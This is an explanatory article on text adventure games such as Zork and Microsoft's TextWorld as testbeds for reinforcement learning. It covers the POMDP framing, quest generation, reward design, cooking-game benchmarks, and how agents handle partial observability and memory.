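# Text games such as TextWorld as tests of partial observability, long action sequences and common sense

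## What is a text game, and why study learning with one?

A text game is a computer program that describes a simulated world in words and lets a player act in it through commands, usually typed. People also call such programs interactive fiction or text adventures. AI researchers use them to study how a program learns to act when it sees only part of its world, when a task takes many steps, and when everyday knowledge of objects helps. The most famous is Zork, which four programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began writing in 1977. Their company, Infocom, later split it into three parts to fit on home computers, and Microsoft (2025) has released the source code of all three under an open licence.

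Zork I begins with the player "standing in an open field west of a white house". The front door is boarded up, and there is a small mailbox. If the player types *open mailbox*, the program replies that there is a leaflet inside. It then answers *take leaflet* with "Taken."

Those two commands involve most of the basic parts of a text game. The field is a *room*, the term for any separate location, indoors or out, and the rooms and their connections make up the map. The mailbox and the leaflet are *objects*. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) explains that programs of this kind usually store their objects in a tree. The leaflet is under the mailbox and the mailbox is under the room, so taking the leaflet moves it to the player's branch. The objects on that branch are the player's *inventory*. The *parser* is the part of the program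 that turns a typed command into an action or rejects it. Nearly every parser accepts *take* and *go*, but only some accept *dig*, *swim* or *tickle*, and part of playing is finding out which commands work. Zork I also keeps a *score*, with a maximum of 350 points, most of which the player earns by finding treasures and bringing them home.

Very little of this is visible at the start. Maher (2012), in *Exploring Zork, Part 1*, plays through the opening and finds the first of the game's 19 treasures, a jewelled egg, in a bird's nest up a tree. The living room of the white house has a trophy case for the treasures, a brass lantern and a large rug. Moving the rug uncovers a trap door to the underground world where most of the game takes place. The door crashes shut behind the player, and somebody bars it from above. A player who left the lantern upstairs is now in the dark with a grue, a monster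 that eats adventurers.

Zork is a *parser-based* game because the player composes each command. In a *choice-based* game, the program prints a list of possible commands and the player picks one. In a *hypertext-based* game, the player clicks on a link in the description. Software can turn a parser-based game into a choice-based one by giving the player a list of the *admissible commands*, which are those that the game accepts and that change the state of the world at that moment. *TextWorldExpress* (Jansen and Côté, 2022) calls this the "valid-action handicap" and reports that most of the best-performing agents of the time needed it.

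The handicap matters when comparing scores. An agent with the list never has to work out that mailboxes open, because the list includes *open mailbox*. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, a widely used interface between learning programs and human-written games, and tested two kinds of agent on 32 of those games. The agent that picked from the list averaged 10.7% of the available points, while the one that had to fill in command templates such as "put _ in _" averaged 6.1%, even though it also had the list as an aid during training.

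### A text game as a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner, or *agent*, learns how to act from the rewards it receives, without being shown the right move. At each step the agent gets an observation from its *environment*, which here is the game, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole playthrough, or *episode*. Many methods also train an estimate of *value*, the reward still to come from a given situation. Moving the rug in Zork gives no reward, but it leads to a situation with a higher value because it opens the way underground.

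The usual mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot acts only on its latest sensor reading, it will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, which is rarely right. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent does not see that state directly.

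Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, write a text game as a POMDP with seven parts, (S, T, A, Ω, O, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state sₜ holds everything the program stores at turn t, such as where the player and every object are and which doors are locked, including all that the player has not yet found.
- T gives the transition probabilities. T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, cₜ) is the probability that the command cₜ takes the game from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁. In most text games one outcome has probability 1, but Zork I has some chance in it.
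- A is the set of actions, and the actions are words. The agent builds a command one word at a time and ends it with a special "return" symbol.
- Ω is the set of observations, the texts that the game can print.
- O gives the observation probabilities. O(oₜ | sₜ, cₜ₋₁) is the probability of seeing the text oₜ in state sₜ after the command cₜ₋₁. This is the part that keeps the leaflet out of sight until the player opens the mailbox.
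- R is the reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does in a given state. Where a game keeps score, researchers normally use the points gained.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The agent's task is to make the expected value of the sum Σ γᵗrₜ as large as possible, where rₜ is the reward at turn t. With γ at 0.9, a point that lies twenty turns ahead is worth about 0.12 of a point now. With γ at 0.99 it is worth about 0.82. The choice therefore decides whether a distant treasure has any pull on the next move. (Kaelbling and colleagues leave γ out of their own tuple and treat it as part of the goal, which makes no practical difference.)

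Oddly, A contains single words in this definition, while T and O depend on whole commands. An agent that follows the definition exactly makes several choices before anything in the game world changes. Hausknecht and colleagues instead treat the whole command as the action, which is easier to think about.

The model also has no separate class of actions for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that almost everything the robot does both changes the world and gives it information. Similarly, *open mailbox* both changes the state and reveals the leaflet. To play well, an agent has to weigh what it will learn from a command as well as the reward it will get.

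### What makes these games hard

By 2018, RL had already produced strong players of Go and Ms. Pac-Man. In *TextWorld*, Microsoft Research's announcement of the software, Geoff Gordon, a research manager at the lab that built it, said that those agents had fairly simple observations and actions, such as screen images and joystick positions. In a text game, observations and actions are both language, and the game poses several other difficulties as well.

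Much of the game's state is hidden from the player. Someone who finds a locked blue chest has to remember whether they saw a blue key in an earlier room, and the chest's description may not mention that it is locked.

A text game has a huge number of possible commands, and almost all of them are useless. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 700⁴, or about 240 billion, four-word commands. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that a parser might accept 100 million of them and that perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment, so an agent typing four words at random would find one of those about once in 2.4 billion tries. Current work still limits the set of commands before training starts. For example, *PriorZero* (2026), which trains agents on four Jericho games, sets the size of the action space for Zork I at 55.

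Rewards in text games are sparse. Côté and colleagues put the usual rate at one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps for a player who makes no mistakes, and a learner makes many mistakes, so it is rewarded less often. Sparse rewards make it hard to work out which earlier actions led to a later reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. For example, flipping a switch may have no visible effect but be essential to finishing the game. The Infocom games can take people more than 30 hours and hundreds of precise commands, according to *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark built on them.

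The agent has to explore, because it can't finish a game with a fixed set of reactions to what is on the screen. It must open boxes and try exits without knowing whether it will find anything, and it can't use those turns for actions it already knows will earn reward.

People also know an object's *affordances*, the actions it allows. Someone who reads that there is a tree nearby will think of climbing it or chopping it down, not eating or driving it. Hausknecht and colleagues trace this knowledge to years of physical experience with things like chests and cabinets, and observe that an agent without it has "no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it".

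A human-written game poses most of these problems at once, so when an agent fails, the score alone does not show which problem caused the failure. This was the main reason for building TextWorld, which generates simpler games and lets researchers control the difficulties separately. In 2018, Côté and colleagues wrote that games like Zork were beyond the learning algorithms of the time. That claim has become outdated, though more slowly than one might expect. Gerrits (2026), in *Playing With AI*, tested chatbots on Zork in February 2026, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of the 350 points. Later the same year James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reported that a newer Anthropic model had solved a ten-room game written from scratch as a private test.

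### Why use text at all?

Côté and colleagues argued for studying learning with text games because language abstracts away complicated physical processes. In their example, an agent can learn through text that opening a door gives access to the next room, and use that fact in a plan, without learning to turn a knob in three-dimensional space. Researchers can then study planning and control separately from seeing and moving.

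Text games make it easier to tell why an agent failed. If a robot fails to fetch an apple from a fridge, it may not have recognised the fridge, its hand may have slipped on the handle, or it may never have looked for an apple there. A text game rules out the first two explanations. It adds another, because an agent can have the right idea but phrase it in a way that the parser rejects. Giving the agent a list of admissible commands prevents this, but has the drawback already described.

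Text games are also practical to study because their worlds take little work to build. Jansen notes that a new object in a 3D simulator needs a 3D model, and that a new kind of action, such as sawing something in half, can take a lot of work to add if the physics engine does not already support it. In Inform 7, a programming language for text games that reads like English, the sentence "A stove is in the Kitchen" puts a stove in the kitchen. Text games therefore tend to offer dozens of verbs and thousands of workable verb-object combinations, while 3D environments typically offer movement and one or a few ways of handling objects.

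Speed is a more limited advantage of text games. Jansen and Côté compared how many steps per second various simulators could run, timing the text simulators themselves and taking the figures for 2D and 3D ones from a 2022 paper by Zholus and colleagues. AI2-THOR, a 3D household simulator, ran at 30 steps per second with a graphics processor, TextWorld at 300, and a simple 2D grid world at 3,000. Jericho ran at only 1, because it finds the admissible commands by trying every candidate and checking whether the world has changed. Jansen and Côté's own simulator exceeds a million steps per second on an ordinary multi-core desktop computer, but it reimplements only three small text games and doesn't speed up others such as Zork. Speed matters a lot for RL agents that learn from enormous numbers of attempts, since a billion steps would take more than five weeks at TextWorld's rate. It matters much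 less for large language models, which are themselves slower than the game.

Scoring is exact because the program tracks the true state of the world, so nobody has to judge whether an agent's answer was good enough. An agent can get full credit for finishing a task in a way that no researcher foresaw. But an exact score can still be a poor measure of how well an agent played, depending on how the game awards points. Adventure, the 1976 game that inspired Zork, gives players 36 points at the start in the version that Côté and colleagues used, so all three of their simple test agents finished with the same score. In Zork III, a player can reach a high score without winning.

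However, the physical detail that text leaves out may be part of common sense. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. They argue that a full answer draws on having handled all three, since an orange has a weight and texture close to a baseball's but a peel like a banana's.

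## How does TextWorld build a game and set its difficulty?

TextWorld has two main parts. The *generator* builds a game from a specification, such as five rooms, ten objects and a quest of five commands. A *quest* is a sequence of actions that wins the game, though other sequences may also win. The *engine* represents the game world as a collection of facts and determines which actions are possible.

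Côté and colleagues explain TextWorld using an example game set in a kitchen, which contains a table and a closed fridge with an apple inside. The quest takes three commands: *open fridge*, *take apple from fridge* and *eat apple*. Most TextWorld games are larger, but the software builds them the same way.

### The kitchen as a set of facts

The engine stores the start of this game as five facts:

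```
at(P, kitchen) ⊗ at(fridge, kitchen) ⊗ at(table, kitchen)
    ⊗ closed(fridge) ⊗ in(apple, fridge)
```

P is the player, and ⊗ joins facts that hold at the same time. (Côté and colleagues describe the fridge as closed but write open(fridge) in their formula. The quest needs it closed.)

Actions are rules that replace some facts with others. The quest uses three of them:

```
open(C)    ::  $at(P, R) ⊗ $at(C, R) ⊗ closed(C)              ⊸  open(C)
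take(F, C) ::  $at(P, R) ⊗ $at(C, R) ⊗ $open(C) ⊗ in(F, C)    ⊸  in(F, I)
eat(F)     ::  in(F, I)                                       ⊸  eaten(F)
```

C stands for any container, F for any food and R for any room, while I is the player's inventory. An action requires the facts to the left of the arrow ⊸ and produces the fact to the right of it. The notation comes from *linear logic*, in which using a fact normally consumes it. Opening the fridge, for example, consumes closed(fridge) and produces open(fridge). In ordinary logic a true statement stays true, so closed(fridge) would remain alongside open(fridge). The dollar sign marks facts that an action requires but does not consume, such as the player's being in the kitchen.

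To find out what the player can do, the engine looks for every rule whose left side matches the current facts. This is one step of *forward chaining*. At the start of the game only *open fridge* matches. Once the fridge is open, the player can close it again or take the apple. A player who holds the apple can eat it, put it back, put it on the table or close the fridge. TextWorld gets its list of admissible commands in this way, without having to try out every candidate as Jericho does. (Its list also includes commands such as *look*, which return information but change nothing.)

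If the engine repeats the step from every new state, it finds all the states of the game. The kitchen has eight, because the fridge can be open or closed and the apple can be in the fridge, in the player's inventory, on the table or eaten. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of rooms and objects, so this is only practical for small games.

### Building the quest backwards

Most paths through those eight states would make poor quests, since a player could open and close the fridge forever. The generator therefore accepts an action only if it requires a fact that the previous action produced. Taking the apple requires open(fridge), which comes from opening the fridge, and eating the apple requires in(apple, I), which comes from taking it. The generator also rejects any sequence that returns to an earlier state. Whatever the last action produces becomes the winning condition,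 which here is eaten(apple).

One way to find a quest is to start from a finished world and list action sequences until one has the right ending. This takes too long in a large world, so TextWorld can also start from the ending and work backwards, creating objects as it needs them. In the kitchen it goes like this:

1. The player stands in the kitchen, and the last action will be *eat apple*.
2. The player can only eat an apple they are holding, so the generator creates an apple and puts it in the inventory.
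3. The player must have taken the apple from somewhere, so the generator creates an open fridge and puts the apple inside.
4. The player must have opened the fridge, so the generator closes it. This is the starting state.

Côté and colleagues call the creation of missing objects and facts *fact creation*. Because the generator starts from a winning state and undoes one legal action at a time, the player can always win from the starting state. Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.generator.chaining*, the current version of this part of the generator, allows a step to create a fact only if the fact involves a new object. For example, the generator can create a fridge, but it can't add a fact about a fridge and an apple that both already exist.

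In the 2018 version, each action depended only on the one before it. Côté and colleagues listed this as a limitation because adventure games often have several subquests. The current code can build parallel subquests. It also requires any action that follows a walk to depend on both the new location and something the player did before setting off. For example, the player could take a key, go east and unlock a chest.

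### From facts to a playable game

To map a larger game, the generator lays out rooms on a grid using a procedure based on a random walk, a path that takes each step in a random direction. A smaller grid packs the rooms more tightly and tends to create more loops. The generator then places objects in rooms at random, with every room equally likely.

Next, the generator turns the facts into English with a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for replacing symbols with words or further symbols. For a red box, it might fill in the template "There is a [object-noun] here. It is [object-adjective]." Object names combine a noun with an optional adjective, which can be a clue, because a red key always opens the red chest. Room descriptions change with the facts, so the fridge's contents appear once the player has opened it.

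Finally, the generator writes the game as Inform 7 source code. Côté and colleagues chose Inform because its parser had benefited from more than twenty years of fixes. The current version of TextWorld normally compiles the code for the Z-machine, the virtual computer that Infocom's games run on, so researchers can run Zork and generated games through the same interface.

### Rewarding progress

By default, a generated game gives a reward only when the player wins. Since the engine knows the full state, TextWorld can also give an *intermediate reward* after each command. The engine keeps a sequence of commands that would win from the current state and checks whether the last command made it shorter or longer. Microsoft's *Source code for textworld.envs.tw* has the exact rule: the reward is +1 if the sequence got shorter, −1 if it got longer and 0 if its length stayed the same, with +1 for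 winning and −1 for losing. A wandering player in the kitchen might collect these rewards:

| Command | Commands still needed to win | Intermediate reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 3 | |
| open fridge | 2 | +1 |
| take apple from fridge | 1 | +1 |
| put apple on table | 2 | −1 |
| take apple from table | 1 | +1 |
| close fridge | 1 | 0 |
| eat apple | 0 | +1 |

This reward makes credit assignment much easier, because the agent learns at once whether a command helped. But it also reveals hidden information, since an agent gets +1 for walking towards a key it has never seen. The reward is therefore more useful for training than for testing exploration. The winning sequence is also not necessarily the shortest, and an agent that leaves it for an equally good route may get a negative reward.

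### What the experimenter can set

The example command in Côté and colleagues' guide to the software asks for five rooms, ten objects, a quest of at least five commands and the random seed 1234. The seed fixes the generator's random choices, so another researcher can rebuild the same game. TextWorld's *tw-make*, the tool that runs such commands, has dozens of further options. Together with the information that an agent can request during play, they allow researchers to vary most of the difficulties of text games separately:

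| Setting | Choices | Difficulty it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rooms | Number, compactness of the map, doors | Exploring, and remembering the map |
| Objects | Number and types | Size of the state space, and picking out what matters |
| Quest | Length, and number of subquests | Planning and credit assignment |
| Vocabulary | Adjectives, synonyms, a "house" or "basic" theme | Understanding language |
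| Information revealed | From the current description alone to every fact in the game | Partial observability |
| Instructions | Every step, only the last step, or none | Working out the goal |
| Reward | Only on winning, or along the way | Sparse reward |
| Form of commands | Free typing, a restricted vocabulary, or a list to pick from | Producing a valid command |

The vocabulary setting can change a game's wording without changing the game. In an example from Côté and colleagues, the house theme has a "chilled sandwich" on the floor, and the basic theme calls the same object "adj6 snack6". An agent that does well only in the house version is relying on the meaning of the words. Researchers can also keep the same object types but change their names between training and test, to see whether an agent can work out that an unfamiliar object is a container.

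Changing how much the agent can see is just as easy. TextWorld can describe a chest only as blue, or add that it is locked and has a red apple inside. At the extreme, it can give the agent the full list of winning commands, so the agent only has to copy them.

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters using RL on games with two rooms, three objects and a quest of four commands. They then repeated the training on games with four times as many rooms, four times as many objects, or both. The model had to write its own commands rather than choose them from a list.

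| Game | Success before training | Success after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 17% | 88% |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 7% | 68% |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 8% | 54% |
| 8 rooms, 12 objects | 3% | 51% |

Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that keeping track of objects is harder than finding the way, which is a bit hasty because nine extra objects and six extra rooms can't be measured in a common unit. Their transfer results seem more informative. The model trained in eight rooms with three objects scored 50% in the two-room games with twelve objects, almost as much as the model trained on those games. The model trained in two rooms with twelve objects scored only 27% in the eight-room games, against 68% for the model trained on them. Practice at exploring therefore transferred much better than practice at tracking objects.

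Other researchers make the test games harder than the training games. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), for example, trains agents on easier quests, then tests them on quests of 8 to 13 steps in up to eight rooms.

### The first agents to try it

Côté and colleagues tested three agents in 2018, none of which had trained on TextWorld games. BYU used word associations to guess which verbs go with which nouns. Golovin used a language model trained on fantasy books, along with separate routines for exploring, fighting and managing its inventory. The third agent, Simple, picked at random from eleven commands such as *north*, *take all* and *YES*.

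The agents played 50 human-written games for 1,000 steps each. They scored little on some and nothing on many, and never won. The Simple agent did relatively well on Detective, but a player can finish that game mostly by walking around.

The generated test was Treasure Hunter. The game puts the agent and two objects at random places on a map, and the opening message names the object to fetch. Picking up the right object scores +1 and the wrong one −1, and either ends the game. An agent that picks up neither within 1,000 steps scores 0. There are 30 levels, which go from five rooms without doors to twenty rooms with locked doors and containers. Côté and colleagues generated 100 games for each level they tested and let each agent play every game once, so no agent could memorise a solution. In place of Simple they used an agent that chose at random from the admissible commands. These were some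 of the average scores:

| Level | Rooms | Random choice from list | BYU | Golovin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.16 | −0.33 | −0.35 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The BYU and Golovin agents could handle little beyond level 1. At level 30 both used more than 900 steps per game on average, so their near-zero scores mostly mean that they never picked up either object. The random agent needed only about 108 steps, but unlike them it had the list of admissible commands, so the comparison mainly shows how much that list helps.

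The random agent also did better at level 30 than at level 5, even though level 30 has four times as many rooms and much longer quests. The level number was therefore not a reliable measure of how hard a game was for a given agent. Experiments are needed to find out how much harder more rooms and longer quests make a game.

### The cooking games

The most widely used TextWorld games are about cooking. Microsoft Research created them for a public competition in 2019. The player has to find the kitchen, read a cookbook, collect the ingredients, cut and cook them according to the recipe, prepare the meal and eat it. The recipe, the house and the ingredients' locations change from game to game.

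According to *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (2019), the competition provided 4,440 training games, with 20 games in each of 222 types. The name of each type lists what makes it difficult. In "recipe3 + take3 + open + drop + go9", the player has to find three ingredients in a house with nine rooms, open doors or containers on the way, and sometimes drop one thing to pick up another. A player earns one point for finding each ingredient, one for each correct cutting or cooking step, one for finishing the meal and one for eating it. The maximum score is therefore 11 points when three ingredients all need finding, cutting and cooking.

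To prevent memorisation, the designers also kept some foods out of the training games. TextWorld's *The Cooking Game* reports that the test games contain these foods, as well as familiar foods that need an unfamiliar preparation. For example, an agent that learned to slice a carrot may have to dice one in the test.

Unlike the kitchen with the apple, these games can become unwinnable after a mistake. An agent that slices a carrot when the recipe calls for chopping can't undo the cut. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) uses cooking games with up to 12 rooms and ends an episode after a wrong cut or a burnt ingredient, because TextWorld then reports that the game can no longer be won.

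Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems, the competition* reports the results of a contest in which agents played 514 hidden test games ten times each, with 100 commands per attempt. Agents could request extra information, but doing so lowered their score. The winner, data scientist Pedro Lima, built an agent from two copies of BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. One copy found the names of objects and put them into command templates, and the other estimated how promising each command was. A formula then raised the estimates of commands the agent had tried less often in the same state. The agent earned 91.9% of the points, or 70.8% after the penalty for using templates and extra descriptions.

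Microsoft Research described the agent's ability to track the state and plan as clearly limited, and concluded that the games did not require much long-term planning. Lima agreed that there was still "a large gap" between these games and real ones.

Language models have since come close to full marks on the standard cooking games. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten of them, one for each difficulty level, without any training on the games. The easiest takes 7 moves and the hardest 44. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 95.5% of the points, and the best of the models that reason at length before answering got 100%.

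### TextWorldExpress

TextWorld is slow because every generated game runs on the Z-machine, which its makers designed to work on many kinds of computer rather than to be fast. TextWorldExpress instead has its games written directly into its code. These are the cooking games, Coin Collector, in which the player searches rooms for a coin, and a game about tidying a house. Jansen and Côté measured 212,000 steps per second on a single processor thread, about 700 times TextWorld's speed. Researchers who control it from Python, as most do, get about 32,000 steps per second. For short games, the simulator can also work out every possible playthrough in advance and then look up each next state. This raises the speed to 4 million steps per second, but a one-gigabyte file covers only the first 8 to 12 steps of one game.

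TextWorldExpress is faster than TextWorld but less flexible. Adding a game to it takes about a day of programming, whereas TextWorld has its own language for creating games. Its parser is also stricter. Cui and colleagues note that TextWorld can treat *take lamp*, *get lamp* and *pick up lamp* as the same command, while TextWorldExpress accepts only the exact wording in its list of valid actions. Scores from the two simulators are therefore not interchangeable for agents that write their own commands, even on the same kind of game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged lower on TextWorldExpress, at 81.6%, but the games there were also longer, so the parser may not be the reason.

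### What generated games leave out

In TextWorld, the same command in the same state always has the same result. Nothing changes unless the player acts, so a door never locks by itself after ten turns. The generator described by Côté and colleagues also creates no other characters, whereas Zork I has a wandering thief and a troll that the player fights. An agent trained only on generated games therefore gets no practice with setbacks it did not cause.

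The prose is also much simpler than a human author's. The grammar fills in templates one element at a time, and Côté and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to connect one sentence to the next. A typical result is "You make out a type G chest." An agent can learn to read such sentences from a few patterns, but those patterns may not help it read Zork.

It matters more for the study of common sense that the games contain only the everyday knowledge their designers put in. The general rules are sensible, since keys open locks and people can eat food. But the basic generator scatters objects at random, so knowing where things belong doesn't help the player find them. In one of Côté and colleagues' examples, the player has to put a grape on a bench in a steam room. The cooking games are more realistic, with ingredients in places such as the fridge, the pantry and the garden. In TextWorldExpress,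 the pantry is often next to the kitchen and never next to the bedroom.

Even there, some of the knowledge is a convention of the game. An oven always roasts, a stove always fries and a barbecue always grills. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) gives its model these rules in the instructions before play begins. A real cook can roast a pepper on a covered barbecue, but in the game this produces a grilled pepper, which doesn't satisfy a recipe that asks for a roasted one.

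## How do text games test an agent on what it cannot see?

In a text game, the same description can call for different commands depending on what happened earlier. Côté and colleagues use the example of a locked blue chest. Suppose three players read the same description of the chest. A player who is carrying a blue key should unlock it, one who saw the key three rooms back should go and get it, and one who has never seen the key should keep exploring.

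Replies to commands can be just as ambiguous. A game may answer both *take blue key* and *take red apple* with "Taken", so an agent that reads only the reply can't tell what it is now holding. Typing *inventory* would list what the agent is holding, but it uses a turn and gives no information about other rooms.

An agent may lack information for three reasons. The information may be in an *unexplored place*, such as a room the agent has not entered, so the agent has to go there. It may be an *unstated property* of something in plain view, such as whether a chest is locked, which the agent can learn by examining the chest or trying to open it. Or it may be *forgotten history*, which the game has already printed but the agent did not keep or can't find in its records. Exploring more to recover forgotten history is wasteful because the agent has already received the information.

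### The belief state

An agent could deal with forgotten history by keeping every observation and command. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a more compact record that is just as good for choosing actions. A *belief state* b gives a probability b(s) to each state s that the world might be in, given everything the agent has seen and done. The probabilities add up to 1. When the agent enters a command c and gets an observation o, the new probability of a state s′ is:

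```
b′(s′)  =  O(o | s′, c) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, c) b(s)  /  Pr(o | c, b)
```

The sum gives the predicted probability of s′ by adding up the chances that the command led there from each state the world might have been in. The agent then multiplies this prediction by O, the probability of getting this observation if s′ is the true state. Finally, it divides by the overall probability of the observation so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

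Suppose a player needs an apple, which is in the fridge with probability 0.6, in the cupboard with probability 0.3 or in the drawer with probability 0.1. The player opens the fridge and finds it empty. Opening a fridge doesn't move apples, so the prediction step changes nothing, and the observation does all the work:

| Place | Probability before | Chance of an empty fridge if the apple is there | Product | Probability after |
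| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fridge | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cupboard | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Drawer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.4, gives the last column, which shows that the player has learned something about the cupboard without touching it.

The belief state also gives the best order for the search. A player who searches the places from most to least probable opens 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 containers on average. Searching in random order takes 2.0, and searching in the reverse order takes 2.5. Knowing where people keep apples saves half an opening on average compared with searching at random. If the apple were equally likely to be in any of the three places, every order would take 2.0 on average and this knowledge would not help. It does not help in TextWorld's basic games either, because they place objects at random.

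Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief state is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that no other detail of the past would help the agent earn more reward. The most probable state alone is not sufficient. A lost robot that acts only on its best guess may walk the wrong way, but if it also tracks its uncertainty, it can look for a landmark first.

Exact belief states are rarely practical in text games because there are too many possible states and the agent would need to know T and O, the rules of a game it is still learning. Researchers have therefore given agents substitutes.

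### Recurrent networks and Coin Collector

Early agents used *recurrent networks*, neural networks that carry a set of numbers from one turn to the next and update it with each observation. An early observation can therefore still influence a much later command. In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of memory on Coin Collector, a set of TextWorld games they designed for the purpose.

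The player starts at one end of a chain of rooms and has to take a coin at the other end. A game's level is the length of the shortest path. Easy games have no dead ends. Medium games have one dead end beside each room on the path, and hard games have two, so every exit from a room on the path leads to another room. The game accepts only *take coin* and the four compass directions. Because there is little else to learn, the games mostly test whether an agent can avoid returning to rooms it has already tried.

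Yuan and colleagues compared a recurrent agent with one that received only the latest observation and its own previous command. When only the coin earned a reward, neither agent learned to solve even simple games. The researchers then added a bonus for discovery during training. One version shrank each time the agent met the same observation, counting across all of training. The other gave one point the first time the agent met an observation in each episode. This second version worked better on harder games, and recurrence also became more useful as the training games got harder.

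The agents then played games they had not seen in training, with the bonus switched off. After training on 500 easy games at level 10, both the recurrent and non-recurrent agents solved easy games at level 30 almost perfectly. In the hard games, surprisingly, the non-recurrent agent was nearly perfect, while the plain recurrent agent generalised less well.

Yuan and colleagues examined the successful agent's commands and found that, apart from backing out of dead ends, it always tried the exits in anticlockwise order. People do the same in a maze when they keep one hand on the wall. This strategy always works in Coin Collector because the maps have no loops, so an agent can solve a test designed to require memory while remembering only its previous command. On a map with loops, wall-following can lead an agent round in circles.

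The trick also doesn't give the shortest route. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) tested agents on hard games with a 30-step solution. The non-recurrent agent's solutions averaged 38 steps and the recurrent agent's averaged 42. Go-Explore, which returns to places it has already reached and explores onward from them, always found the 30-step solution and needed about half as many interactions with the game.

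### Belief graphs

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The state of a TextWorld game has a much clearer structure, because most of its facts link two things, as in "the apple is in the fridge". *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose memory is a graph of such links. Earlier agents, including some for Jericho's games, used hand-written rules to fill in their graphs, but this one learned to do it from the text.

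The agent's *belief graph* covers 10 types of relation and 99 entities. For every relation and every pair of entities, it stores a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the relation seems to hold, or 98,010 numbers in all. On each turn, a neural network computes how the graph should change from the new text, the last command and the current graph. Adhikari and colleagues trained this network in two ways, neither of which used correct graphs. One was to have it reconstruct the game's text from the graph, and the other was to have it distinguish the real text from a passage picked at random. They then used RL to train a second network to choose from a list of commands.

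The test was a set of unseen cooking games. Adhikari and colleagues compared each agent with one that had no memory and reported the average improvement relative to that agent's score:

| What the agent had | Relative improvement |
| --- | --- |
| Recurrent memory | 3.9% |
| Learned belief graph and latest text | 24.2% |
| True graph of the whole game | 81.6% |

The true graph includes facts that the player has not discovered yet, so no memory could be expected to match it. But the true graph also helped where there was little to discover. In the easiest games, agents trained on 100 games scored 62.5% without memory, 62.5% with the belief graph and 95% with the true graph. These games have a single room, so knowing the map can't explain the difference. Some of it probably comes from having the facts in a tidy form, so the 81.6% shouldn't be attributed to partial observability alone.

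The belief graph is not a belief state in the strict sense, since its numbers are not probabilities. The researchers also supplied the lists of possible entities and relations, which a player of an unfamiliar game would have to discover. Still, the graded numbers seem to have helped. A version of the agent that stored each fact as simply true or false improved on the baseline by only 14.9%, even though it had learned from correct graphs. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that mistakes accumulate in a true-or-false graph, and that the agent recovers from them more easily when the graph uses graded numbers.

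### Keeping the whole transcript

Many language-model agents now keep the whole game transcript in their *context*, the text the model processes before each reply. Nothing is lost until the context is full, but the model still has to find the relevant line and draw the right conclusion from it.

Models often fail to use what they have already observed. In *TextQuests*, where transcripts can exceed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), models became more likely to repeat earlier actions as the transcript grew. In one case, they only had to reverse their route to climb back down, but they struggled to do this even though the directions were in the transcript. When Gerrits tested chatbots on Zork, ChatGPT repeatedly returned to the mailbox at the start and reopened it, although it had already taken out the leaflet.

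*EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of memory directly. Agents played 15 Jericho games for up to 200 steps, and then each answered roughly 80 questions about its own playthrough. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered with the full transcript in its context. Eleven people also played the games and answered questions about their own playthroughs, first from memory and then with the log.

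| | All questions | Looking up one fact | Spatial questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 with transcript | 49.7% | 76.7% | 34.5% |
| People with log | 65.6% | 80.6% | 54.9% |
| People from memory | 23.2% | 14.1% | 16.5% |

GPT-5.1 was almost as good as people at looking up a single fact but much worse at spatial questions, which often require combining many moves. The people had only a minute per question, and allowing them three minutes raised their overall score with the log to 71.6%. Many of the questions concern details that nobody needs to remember to play well, such as exactly what the player was carrying at a certain step, so people's low scores from memory don't mean that they played badly.

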